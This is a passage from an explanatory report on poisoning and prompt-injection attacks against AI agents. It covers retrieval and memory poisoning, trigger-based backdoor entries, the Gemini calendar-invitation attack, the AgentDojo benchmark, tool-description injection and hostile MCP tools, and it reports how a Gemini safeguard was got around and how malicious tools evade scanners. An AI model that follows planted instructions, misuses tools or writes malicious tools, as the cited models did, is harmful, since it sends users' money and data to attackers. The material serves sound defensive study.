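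These are early results on models from 2023 or before, and the setup favored the attacker. Five planted texts could fill all five retrieval places, and on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model usually saw only false texts. When Zou and colleagues controlled the mixture, one planted text alongside four genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 48% of the time. Two planted texts out of five produced it 76% of the time, and five produced it every time.

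Raising k to 50 while keeping only five planted texts per question cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA to 41%. Rewording the questions was less effective, lowering the success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, so an attacker doesn't need to guess a question's exact words. The planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions the attacker hadn't targeted.

The scoring was slightly lenient because a program counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. It counted one response in which GPT-4 attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers read the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

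The attack's success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets when the target was an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own searches, which may differ a good deal from the question the attacker prepared for. These lower figures are more relevant to an invoice assistant, although the tested agent only answered questions and made no payments.

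### Fuller stores and fewer planted texts

Later experiments suggest that early attacks succeeded partly because the collections held so little correct material on each question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks on five existing datasets and ten expanded versions. In the original Natural Questions data, most searches returned only one correct text. The expanded versions returned more correct texts with higher similarity scores, and every attack became much less effective. The toy store shows the same effect on a smaller scale. These results also suggest that a supplier the firm has paid every month for years is a harder target than one it has paid once.

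Later attacks need fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document, and they argue that earlier methods either needed several or worked only on simple questions. In the benchmark, the attack that held up best on the fuller datasets was also designed to get the most out of each planted text. More correct material therefore makes an attack harder, but it doesn't guarantee that a store can safely absorb a fixed number of false entries.

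### Entries that wait for a trigger

An attacker can also avoid competing with the correct entries. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that, like those MINJA attacked, imitate the most similar records of their past work. Each planted example pairs an ordinary request containing a trigger, which is a chosen word or phrase, with an action the attacker wants.

The researchers used a computer search to find triggers that, when added to any request, move its embedding to a region far from ordinary requests. Requests that contain the trigger land close together there, and their nearest neighbours are the planted examples. A request without the trigger lands among the ordinary entries, so the agent retrieves those instead. Since the region is otherwise nearly empty, a handful of planted examples is enough. Extra true notes about the timber merchant would probably do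 little good, because none of them would contain the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two kinds of retriever. The success rates below are averages over those four combinations, calculated from their results.

| Agent | Entries in the store | Planted | Share planted | Every fetched entry was planted | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | about 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
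| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Patient records | about 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

According to the abstract, the planted share is below 0.1% and the attack success rate averages above 80% on each agent. The first figure is true of the first two agents but not the third. Only the retrieval rate comes close to the second figure, averaging 81.2% over all the tests, and it is well below 80% for the question-answering agent. The retrieval measure is strict because it counts only cases in which all the fetched examples were planted. The rate of harmful outcomes, such as a collision, averaged 62.6%.

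That last figure, 62.6%, is hard to interpret. In one test of the patient-record agent, the model produced the attacker's chosen action in only 7.7% of cases when retrieval succeeded, yet the reported rate of harmful outcomes was 68.9%. If both figures come from the same set of tests, most of the harm cannot have come through that action. One sentence in the paper could also mean that the 62.6% covers only cases in which the agent took the attacker's chosen action. On that reading, multiplying the three averages gives an end-to-end rate of about 30%.

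Chen and colleagues found that poisoning reduced accuracy on requests without the trigger by only 0.74% on average, although accuracy fell from 51% to 47% in one test of the question-answering agent. A firm that judged its assistant by how well it handled everyday invoices would probably not notice the poisoning.

The trigger still has to get into the query, and the bookkeeper is unlikely to type a stranger's odd phrase. But if the assistant built its searches from the text of incoming emails, the attacker could put the trigger in an invoice and choose the day it arrived. Small changes to the trigger weaken the attack but don't stop it. On the driving agent, inserting three random letters cut the retrieval rate from 80.0% to 46.9%, while rephrasing the trigger cut it to 66.0%.

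### If the attacker cannot write to the store

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker has direct access to the store and knows which embedding model it uses. The second assumption is not always necessary, because triggers made for one embedding model often worked on others. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption of direct access by pointing to stores that an outside company hosts, or that developers fill from unverified sources such as Wikipedia. Direct access is plausible for a collection of public documents but much less so for one firm's private notes, and Zang and colleagues say that the assumption may fail in many practical deployments.

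They also measured how much direct access to the memory store helps an attacker. They ran 100 cases on four open-source memory systems, using four attacks that depend on the agent reading and saving hostile content, including those from *Zombie Agents* and GhostWriter. When they put the attacker's text straight into the store, later queries retrieved it 93.1% of the time. When the memory system first processed the text as usual, the rate fell to 77.9%, because summarising and rewriting can remove the words that matched the query.

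Adapting the text to rank higher also lowered the write rate, from 59.4% to 47.3%. An attacker who has to go through the agent's writing routine therefore faces a trade-off between getting text stored and getting it retrieved, which someone with direct access to the memory does not. A trigger may be especially fragile here, since an odd phrase can easily be lost when the agent summarises the text. But the trade-off offers only limited protection. Zang and colleagues' attack, PipePoison, adjusts its text against the whole sequence of writing, retrieval and use, and it changed the agent's behaviour more often than the best earlier attack, by 19.1 percentage points.

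### Other ways to fetch memories

If an agent loads all its memories at the start, as Hermes does with its persistent notes, the attacker doesn't have to guess any query. But the agent also loads the true entries. In the toy store, the context would contain both the false rule and the real one, and the agent might detect the conflict and ask the bookkeeper.

A system can load all its memories only while they fit in the context. After that, an entry needs a permanent place there rather than a high rank. *MemoryDojo* includes Letta, a memory system that keeps a "core memory" in the context across sessions. Poisoned content in that core memory kept reappearing more than 30 sessions after the attack. When Letta already held about 50 earlier conversations, however, the same content rarely reappeared and never changed a later task. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what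 Letta promoted to its core memory.

In another design, a second model chooses which candidate entries the agent sees. The closest evidence comes from document search, where Zou and colleagues attacked CRAG, a system in which a small additional model grades the fetched texts before the main model answers. The attack still succeeded on 74% to 78% of questions, compared with 91% to 99% without the grader. The grader checks whether a text is relevant to the question, and the planted texts are relevant. A model choosing notes for the invoice assistant would have the same difficulty detecting a false account number unless it could also check the number. It would also have to read the notes, so a hostile instruction in one of them might influence its choice.

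A third alternative stores knowledge as a graph. The system extracts entities from the texts, such as a merchant, an invoice or a bank account, and records the relations between them as links. To answer a query, it finds a relevant part of the graph and follows the links outward. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that existing poisoning attacks work less well on such systems than on ordinary top-k search. *KEPo* (2026) explains that a conventional planted text tends to form an isolated fragment of the graph, which ranks low. For example, the system could easily miss a planted note about a merchant that appears nowhere else in the firm's records.

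*MemoryDojo* describes a banking task in which Graphiti, a memory system that stores relations, stored the attacker's text exactly but did not retrieve it. Graphiti's search returns short facts about relations, and the facts it returned left out the attacker's text. Another system, Memora, can bring hostile text into the context even if the query never matched it directly, because it follows links from a retrieved fact back to the original conversation.

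Attackers can also design false content for a graph. The attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* targets relations that several questions depend on, so that one planted text can corrupt several answers. It reached success rates of up to 98%. If many of the firm's payment questions depended on a single link between the merchant and its bank account, one false link would affect them all. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack that alters existing documents instead of adding new ones. Changing less than 0.05% of the text from which the system built its graph cut the accuracy of its answers from 95% to 50%.

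## What a poisoned memory does in later sessions

A false note may do no harm even after it reaches the context window. The model may detect that the account number in the note differs from the one on the invoice, or the task may not involve the merchant. Researchers have to observe later sessions to learn how often a stored note changes what an agent does.

### False memories about the user

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a document that the user gives an assistant to read. The document leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant, so the researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning. At the joinery firm, a supplier's brochure might lead the assistant to store a false note that the bookkeeper wants all payment records copied to an outside archive.

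The researchers built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases the attacker wanted to change what the assistant says, such as which brand it recommends. In the other 200 the attacker wanted to change what an agent does with its tools. Every document used the same reusable wording to deliver its false memory, which the researchers refined using other language models.

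The tests covered six models and two ways of managing memory. In the first, the model that reads the document also decides what to save. In the second, a separate model extracts memories from the conversation afterwards. It received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so a false memory could be stored only if the reply repeated it.

With model-managed memory and no added defences, write rates for the 200 agent actions ranged from 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% on GPT-5.4. With a separate memory model, they ranged from 5.5% on Sonnet to 82.5% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a smaller test of five memory models, the average write rate ranged from 24.3% to 63.8% depending on the memory model.

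Sonnet often recognised the attack, openly refusing in 61.2% of the agent-action cases where it saved nothing. No other model refused in more than about 15% of such cases. But Sonnet stored 64.2% of the false memories that concerned only conversation, so whether it stores a memory seems to depend on how dangerous the content looks. When the researchers tried 25 cases by hand in public web interfaces, the attack planted its memory 24 times on Sonnet and 24 times on ChatGPT. They chose those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so this is not a typical write rate.

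### Related and unrelated tasks

To measure the later effects, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed 400 false memories, half of them about agent actions, with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. Half of these sessions concerned a subject related to the false memory. The agent tasks ran in a simulated OpenClaw workspace, and a language model judged whether the agent had carried out or attempted the attacker's action.

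On related agent tasks, a separate model that selected useful memories retrieved 94% to 98% of the false ones. Once a false memory was in the context, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The paper's introduction calls the 60–89% range a retrieval rate, but its results table and abstract show that it is the use rate given retrieval. On unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate was 13% to 18%, and the use rate given retrieval was 6% to 17%.

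Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call contextual assimilation. A relevant false memory resembles an ordinary preference or a step in the user's usual routine, so the model can follow it while also doing what the user asked. A note about copying payment records fits into a session about paying invoices but looks out of place when the bookkeeper wants a van serviced.

The low retrieval rate on unrelated tasks depended on the model that selected the memories. When the researchers replaced it with an embedding search that returned five of 40 to 60 entries, 98% to 99% of the false agent-action memories came back even on unrelated tasks. They suggest this happened because stored operating instructions resemble requests for agent work in general. With such a search, protection depends on the model ignoring the false memories retrieved.

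When models other than Sonnet didn't act on a false memory, they usually ignored it without saying so. Each openly refused in 1 to 12 of 200 sessions, compared with 49 for Sonnet. An ignored memory stays in the store, where a more closely related request may retrieve it again, and the user has had no warning.

Sonnet's tendency not to store dangerous memories also offers limited protection against those already stored. On related tasks, it acted on 60% of the false agent-action memories in its context. If the joinery firm switched its assistant from GPT-5.4 to Sonnet but kept the old notes, it would keep much of the risk from the memories GPT-5.4 had stored.

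### Multiplying the three rates

For GPT-5.4 on related agent tasks, multiplying the write, retrieval and use rates gives 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83, or 78.9%. In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues followed each false memory through all the steps for five models and found an overall rate of only 63.0% for GPT-5.4. The table compares the products of the study's separate rates with the overall rates from the appendix, in per cent.

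| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 78.9 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 67.3 | – |

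Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step. The main experiment did not measure the retrieval and use rates this way. Sonnet had stored too few false memories to test, so the researchers gave every model a standard set. They built the set by asking each model directly to save each memory. When a model refused, they used the wording that a more compliant model had saved. Sonnet saved only 56.5% of the agent-action memories on request, and GPT-5.4 saved 81%. The retrieval and use rates therefore include memories that the model being tested had refused to store.

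Suppose an agent always stores false memories of one kind but acts on only 20% of them, and stores only 20% of another kind but always acts on those. If the two kinds are equally common, the average write rate is 60%, and so is the average use rate across the standard set. With perfect retrieval, multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 36%, but only 20% of attempts actually succeed. The study contains hints of this pattern. Memories that would leak private data were among the harder ones to plant, but once they were in the context, agents acted on them more often than on memories in any other category.

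For GPT-5.4, though, most of the gap comes from the write rate. In the end-to-end test, the model stored 81 of the 100 memories intended for related tasks. The selecting model then retrieved 73 of those, and the agent acted on 63. The write rate for the other 100 memories was 79%. The main results give a write rate of 97% for the same 200 agent actions. That figure must come from different runs or settings, because the rate rose only to 85% and 87% even when the researchers let the attacker try several versions of the attack and counted any success. Using 81% as the write rate in the original product gives 65.9%, close to the measured 63.0%.

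Multiplying the three separate rates can also underestimate the measured rate. For Gemini on unrelated tasks, the product is about 1.5%, but the measured rate was 5.0%. The selecting model retrieved 12 of Gemini's 66 stored memories, and the agent acted on 5 of those 12. This is likely because a memory that looks useful enough to select for an unrelated task also looks useful enough to follow. With only five successes, the exact rate is uncertain.

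Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that the study's conditional rates are not end-to-end rates. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* by following every case from the first session to the second. They ran 486 cases on five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings, with the attacker's content saved in memory, files or the data of connected applications.

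On average, the agents stored 77.4% of the attacks. Of the stored attacks, 86.3% returned to the context in the next session, and 64.6% of those had the intended effect. The end-to-end success rate, from storage to intended effect, was 41.9%. In the finance setting, the small model Llama-3.1-8B stored 89.2% of attacks but had an end-to-end rate of only 14.8%. GLM-5.1 stored only half of them but had an end-to-end rate of 38.7%, because it acted on most of the attacks that returned to its context. A test that measured only storage would have wrongly ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the more vulnerable of the two.

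Success also varied with the kind of content. Across all settings, false facts succeeded end to end in 73.6% of cases, unwanted actions in 35.5% and false preferences in 6.8%. In finance alone, the rate for false facts was 58.5%. A stranger's account number in the joinery firm's notes is a false fact of this kind. The low rate for preferences may not hold elsewhere, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that memories promoting a product or brand influenced 41.5% of conversations when those memories were in the context.

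### Many tasks after one poisoned result

Both studies tested a false memory in only one later session, but an assistant that works every Friday could act on it many times. *MemoryDojo* contains 155 trajectories, each a series of sessions that share one memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In each run, the researchers added hostile text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue its ordinary work. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker wanted a small transfer to an outside account.

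The benchmark measures later behaviour in two ways. "Behavioral reach" is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. "Task-level behavioral reach" is the share of all later tasks, pooled across runs, in which it does so. Suppose there are ten runs with 20 later tasks each, and the attack succeeds on one task in each of five runs and on none in the other five. Behavioral reach is then 50%, while task-level behavioral reach is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%.

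The next table gives the results, in percentages, for GPT-5.6 Luna when all tasks in a run came from the same domain and the researchers had not tuned the hostile text to the memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Stored the hostile text | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.92 | 89.84 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
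| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98.39 | 33.43 | 7.76 | 24.73 |
| Letta | Core memory and searchable records | 98.92 | 64.88 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75 | 56.70 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 97.85 | 86.18 | 20.38 | 38.71 |

Four systems stored some form of the hostile text in almost every run, but it affected from under 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it reduces a session to extracted facts, which can leave out the instruction.

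The two measures also distinguish systems that would look alike if only one rate were reported. Letta's rates per task and per run are nearly equal, which suggests that once an attack succeeded, it affected most of the remaining tasks. Graphiti had more affected runs than Letta but only about half the rate per task, so its failures were more scattered. At the joinery firm, Letta's pattern might mean a wrong payment every Friday, while Graphiti's might mean an occasional one that is easier to overlook.

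Next, the researchers had another model revise the hostile text for each memory system, using results from a separate practice environment. The share of tasks affected rose to 44.01% for A-MEM and 46.26% for Letta, although neither system stored the text more often. Most of the increase came from the agent acting on the text more often after retrieval. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 19.35% of the sessions in which it first encountered the revised text, so a test limited to that first session would have badly underestimated the attack.

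These results describe combinations of memory system and model. When the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta, the hostile text was present in every later task but affected only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it was present in 72.21% of later tasks but affected three times as many. Part of the difference may be because the revision process used Luna as its target.

Here too, the revised text had more effect on relevant tasks. In runs that mixed all four domains, it affected 24.04% of Memora's later tasks in the attacker's chosen domain but only 3.24% of those in other domains. Memora still retrieved the text in 71.24% of the tasks outside the chosen domain, so in most of these tasks the agent received the instruction but did not follow it.

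### Old entries and new copies

An attack that lasts for many sessions may depend on a single old entry or on several newer ones. *MemoryDojo* calls the first case persistence, where the agent retrieves an entry that it created or changed in the poisoned session. It calls the second case propagation, where the attacker's content also appears in an entry from a later session and the agent retrieves that entry.

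The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record from which the agent writes new ones, so the agent doesn't just copy old notes into new ones. The poisoned content spreads when it appears in something the agent did or wrote, or when the memory system revises existing entries. If the joinery firm's assistant pays the stranger on the second Friday and saves a record of the transfer, then by the third Friday it has two entries with the false account number. The newer entry accurately records a payment the assistant made.

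With the original hostile text, newer copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions in which an agent retrieved any hostile content, depending on the memory system. With the revised text, the range was 37% to 63%. When an agent retrieved a copy, it usually retrieved the first entry too. In Letta, with the revised text, 52.93% of the sessions with hostile content included both, and fewer than 1% included only copies.

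The researchers suggest that several entries with the same message make an instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but their figures don't prove it. An agent that obeys an instruction more often also leaves more records of having obeyed it, so the copies could be a result of the attack's success instead of a cause. To tell which, researchers would have to delete the copies in some runs and compare what happens next.

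### After fifty harmless conversations

In all the runs described so far, the agent started with an empty memory. To test how existing memories would change the outcome, the researchers loaded an average of 48 conversations about everyday matters, such as which documentaries to watch, before running the 31 trajectories that mixed domains. The agent then read the hostile text in its first task, as before. The table shows the revised attack's results, in per cent, with and without this history.

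| Memory system | Retrieved: empty start | Retrieved: with history | Tasks affected: empty start | Tasks affected: with history | Runs affected: empty start | Runs affected: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 | 37.98 | 8.24 | 4.66 | 46.77 | 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 | 5.32 | 2.73 | 1.54 | 25.00 | 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 | 7.94 | 14.29 | 0.00 | 37.90 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 | 19.38 | 6.43 | 2.58 | 32.26 | 21.77 |
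| Memora | 74.42 | 44.18 | 8.44 | 5.32 | 60.48 | 45.16 |

The attack weakened on every system and stopped working on Letta. Retrieval changed the most. Four systems still saved the hostile text in more than 95% of runs, so storage does not explain the decline. When A-MEM and Memora retrieved the text, the agent still used it about 12% of the time, so nearly all of the reduction on those two systems came from the agent seeing the text less often.

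Chats about documentaries helped, which is a little surprising because unrelated notes could not displace the false one in the toy memory store. The hostile text in *MemoryDojo* probably matched most later requests less closely than that false note matched its query, so even loosely related conversations could outrank it. A false note about one supplier, retrieved when that supplier's invoice arrives, may be much harder to displace with unrelated material.

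The attack in Memora affected only 5.32% of later tasks but 45.16% of runs, because the affected tasks were spread across many runs. The counts can be worked out from the benchmark's make-up. Each of the 31 trajectories ran with four different attack aims, which gives 124 runs and 2,596 later tasks, or about 21 per run. The attack affected 138 of those tasks across 56 runs, an average of about 2.5 per affected run.

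If each later task had independently carried a 5.32% risk, about 59% of the runs would have been affected, given their various lengths. The actual figure was lower because some runs had several bad tasks while many had none. The rate per run matters more to a firm that pays invoices, because sending £6,200 to a stranger would be a serious mistake even if the previous 20 payments were correct.

Existing memories of similar tasks can reduce the effect of hostile text, but how much they help depends on the system. In runs confined to one domain, the researchers also moved the hostile text from the first session to the middle of the series, when the agent already had such memories. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46.26% to 6.65% on Letta, but only from 29.76% to 23.40% on Memora, and it rose slightly on Mem0.

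### Procedures that gain credit through use

Copies of a false fact accumulate as a by-product of the agent's work, but an agent reuses its procedures on purpose. Suppose the assistant's routine for paying the timber merchant contains the stranger's account number. Each Friday the bank confirms the transfer and the assistant records a success. After four weeks the routine has four recorded successes, even though none of them shows that the merchant received the money.

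*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyses this kind of loop in agents that score their past work and use the scores to choose what to repeat. When nobody supplies correct answers, the agent itself or a closely related model assigns the score. An episode with an undeserved high score can then keep guiding later decisions, and repeating it doesn't correct the score if the same judge scores each new attempt.

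*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a bad rule can return after it is deleted. While the agent follows the rule, its actions leave records that reflect it. When the agent later draws lessons from those records, it may arrive at the same rule again. The paper presents this "error reproduction" as a possible mechanism. In its experiments, agents did better on new tasks, at lower cost, when their memory kept the records of past work but used the rules drawn from them only temporarily. Neither of these papers studies an attacker, so applying their findings to planted procedures is an inference.

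Lin and colleagues' survey describes two experiments that measure the effect more directly. In MemoryGraft, Srivastava and He planted false records of successful work, and agents reused them as methods for later tasks without needing a special trigger. Shang and colleagues followed agents that repeatedly turned their experience into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. This second clean-up assumed perfect knowledge of which skills came from which, and a firm would rarely have that knowledge about its own assistant.

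An agent's notes can also state a claim more confidently than the user did. If the bookkeeper mentioned that the merchant might be changing banks, a note could record the change as settled. Lin and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in PASB, a test in which a user tells an agent something in one session and the researchers examine the agent's behaviour in a new one. Editing those notes made the agent rely less on the claim.

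The further claim that procedures are especially prone to this rests mainly on argument. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, argues that a procedure leaves out the evidence that justified it, so a shortcut that worked in one setting can be stored as a general skill. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, found that almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it. Dash and colleagues tested planted procedures on Hermes, but each in only one later session, so their results can't show whether a procedure becomes harder to dislodge with repeated use.

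## How an agent is led to misuse tools it is allowed to call

A false account number in the invoice assistant's notes causes harm when the assistant passes it to the bank-transfer tool, in a call that looks like any other.

### Four decisions behind a call

A model that uses tools has to decide whether to act, which tool to call, which arguments to give it, and in what order to make several calls. Hostile content can change any one of these decisions without changing the others.

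The bookkeeper might ask the assistant only for a list of what is due. If an email posing as a final reminder then leads the assistant to pay an invoice, the assistant has made the wrong decision about whether to act.

A claim in a message can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. Suppose a supplier's message gives new bank details and says that the bookkeeper has already confirmed the change by phone. The agent should email the supplier to ask for confirmation, but because of that claim, it schedules the transfer instead.

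An agent can misuse a permitted tool by passing it the wrong arguments, as in the earlier sections, where the assistant pays the right bill into a stranger's account. It can also make calls in the wrong order. The assistant normally looks up a supplier in the accounts before paying. If something persuades it to pay first, it makes the same two calls but discovers the mismatch only after the money has gone.

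In all four cases the assistant stays within its permissions, because the firm allows it to make transfers in general and not only to pay genuine bills, and this makes it a confused deputy.

Some of these decisions are probably easier to corrupt than others. Changing an argument takes only a false fact, because the assistant was already going to pay someone. Making it act when nobody asked usually takes an instruction, which a cautious model may detect. This fits Xie and colleagues' results, in which planted false facts succeeded about twice as often as planted actions.

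### An invitation that deleted a meeting

Most attacks on tool use start with text that another tool returns. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant, a product in everyday use. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions to Gemini in its title. Many calendars add invitations automatically, depending on the user's settings.

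The victim then asks Gemini what is on their calendar this week. Gemini's main model plans the work and passes it to specialised agents for services such as the calendar, email and home devices. The calendar agent calls its tool for reading events, which returns all the titles, including the hostile one. Gemini treats that title as a request from its user. After the victim's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, Gemini calls its own tool for deleting events and removes one at random.

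The victim had asked only to hear the week's events, so the event title changed both whether Gemini acted and which tool it used. Waiting for a reply also helped the attacker get around a Google safeguard that prevented the calendar agent from starting another agent. The calendar agent's output, including the hostile title, went back to the main model, which could start other agents. With other titles, the researchers used this route to open the windows and switch on the boiler in a connected flat.

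Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 such scenarios, all on their own accounts. They rated ten of them high risk or worse, but rated the deleted meeting a medium risk because a user can reschedule it. Their tests show that the attacks can work but don't measure how often repeated attempts succeed.

They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google expanded the cases in which Gemini needs user approval for sensitive operations, including those on calendar and email data and on home devices. It also improved detection of unsafe links and added a classifier to filter out hostile instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and the defences held, but its statement includes no success rates.

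The researchers estimate that their proposed countermeasures would reduce the likelihood of these attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely". They reached this estimate by scoring the attacker's effort, not by running new attacks.

Asking the user for approval works well against the calendar attack, since a user who wanted to hear her appointments will be surprised by a request to delete one. It would help the bookkeeper less, because she expects the assistant to ask about a payment to the timber merchant, and the only sign of trouble might be a few wrong digits in the account number.

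### Counting successful injections

To compare models, researchers need many cases and a fixed definition of success. An early benchmark, *InjecAgent* (2024), pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals. It gives the model one prepared tool result that contains the attack, so the model doesn't have to plan the tool calls that would retrieve the hostile text.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings (an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools in total. Each setting has a state, such as the emails in an inbox or the transactions in an account, and the agent's tool calls change it.

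AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker's goal in that setting. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill described in a file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to another account. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine attacker's goals, which gives 144 cases, and the four settings together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so the benchmark has since grown.

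The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it and where the user's task will lead the agent to read it. The resulting rates, like those from MPBench, therefore apply only to cases where the text reaches the model.

After each run, a program checks the state, for example whether the money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

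The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that refused every request would score zero on all three, which is the best possible result for attack success but the worst for utility.

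The first results, from June 2024, covered ten models. The main attack was a generic message claiming that the attacker's task had to come before the user's. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector cut the rate to 8%. Attacks rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

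Even without an attack, all the agents solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. The more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out, so a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that, for this reason, AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a user's request to test whether it can achieve the goal at all.

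### A tool's name and description

The invoice assistant's context window includes the name, description and arguments of each of its five tools. The assistant's developer wrote these, so a stranger has no influence over them.

That changes when the firm adds tools from elsewhere. Many agents accept them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The tool's provider offers it through a program called a server. The agent's program gets the names, descriptions and argument lists of the available tools from the server and shows them to the model. When the model requests a tool, the program sends the arguments to the server, which returns the result. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that mcp.so, a public directory of such tools, listed more than 20,000 about a year after it opened.

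Suppose the firm installs a currency converter whose description adds that transfers abroad must go through a certain "clearing account". The model reads this before it opens any email, and it can follow the instruction without calling the converter. High praise in a tool's description can also lead the model to pick that tool over a better one.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much the location of hostile text matters. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo with one extra tool that the attacker controlled. They put exactly the same attack text in the tool's output in half the runs and in its description in the other half.

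On average, the attack succeeded in 37.5% of cases when the attacker's text was in the tool's output and 31.5% when it was in the tool's description, but individual models differed widely. Gemini-3-Flash followed the attacker in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was more vulnerable in the other.

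The more dangerous location for each model was fairly consistent across settings. When Sakib and colleagues identified it from three of the four settings, it was also the more dangerous location in the fourth 76.9% of the time. For most models, testing only the output didn't understate the danger by much. The median difference was 1.4 percentage points, and the average was 9.1, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

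Both versions of this attack assume that the user has installed a tool the attacker controls, which someone who can only send an email could not arrange. The attack text was also fixed in advance. A determined attacker would write separate texts for outputs and descriptions, so the real gap between the two locations could be larger or smaller.

### A tool with hostile code

The attacks described so far depend on the model making a bad decision, but a tool with hostile code can do damage even when the model decides well. For example, when the bookkeeper asks for a price in euros, the assistant can call the converter with the right amount and get the right answer, while the converter's code sends the firm's stored passwords to an attacker.

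Hu and colleagues list three conditions for such an attack: someone must install the tool, the agent must select it, and the tool's code must do the harm. They studied the third. Because the agent runs the tool on the user's device, the code inherits the agent's access to files, often including the agent's memory, document collection and passwords. The code usually has no access to the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them as arguments.

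The researchers defined 13 harmful behaviours. Some leak data, some alter or delete it, and some slow the agent down or lock its files. One inserts false records into the agent's memory. A hostile tool could therefore give an attacker the direct access to the memory store that AgentPoison assumes.

To find out how easily an attacker could produce such tools, the researchers had language models write them and ran each one in a test environment to confirm that it did the intended harm. They collected 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. Despite their safety training, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models produced working examples of every behaviour, at an average cost of one to three US cents per tool.

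The researchers also inserted the hostile functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories. They tested 130 by hand, and each did both its advertised job and the hidden one. Another 4,846 real tools served as a harmless comparison group.

They then tested six scanners. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, raised no false alarms but missed all 1,300 purpose-built tools and nearly all the altered ones it checked. Cisco's MCP Scanner, made for agent tools, also rarely raised false alarms. It caught most tools that sent data to an outside address but missed every tool that planted false memories.

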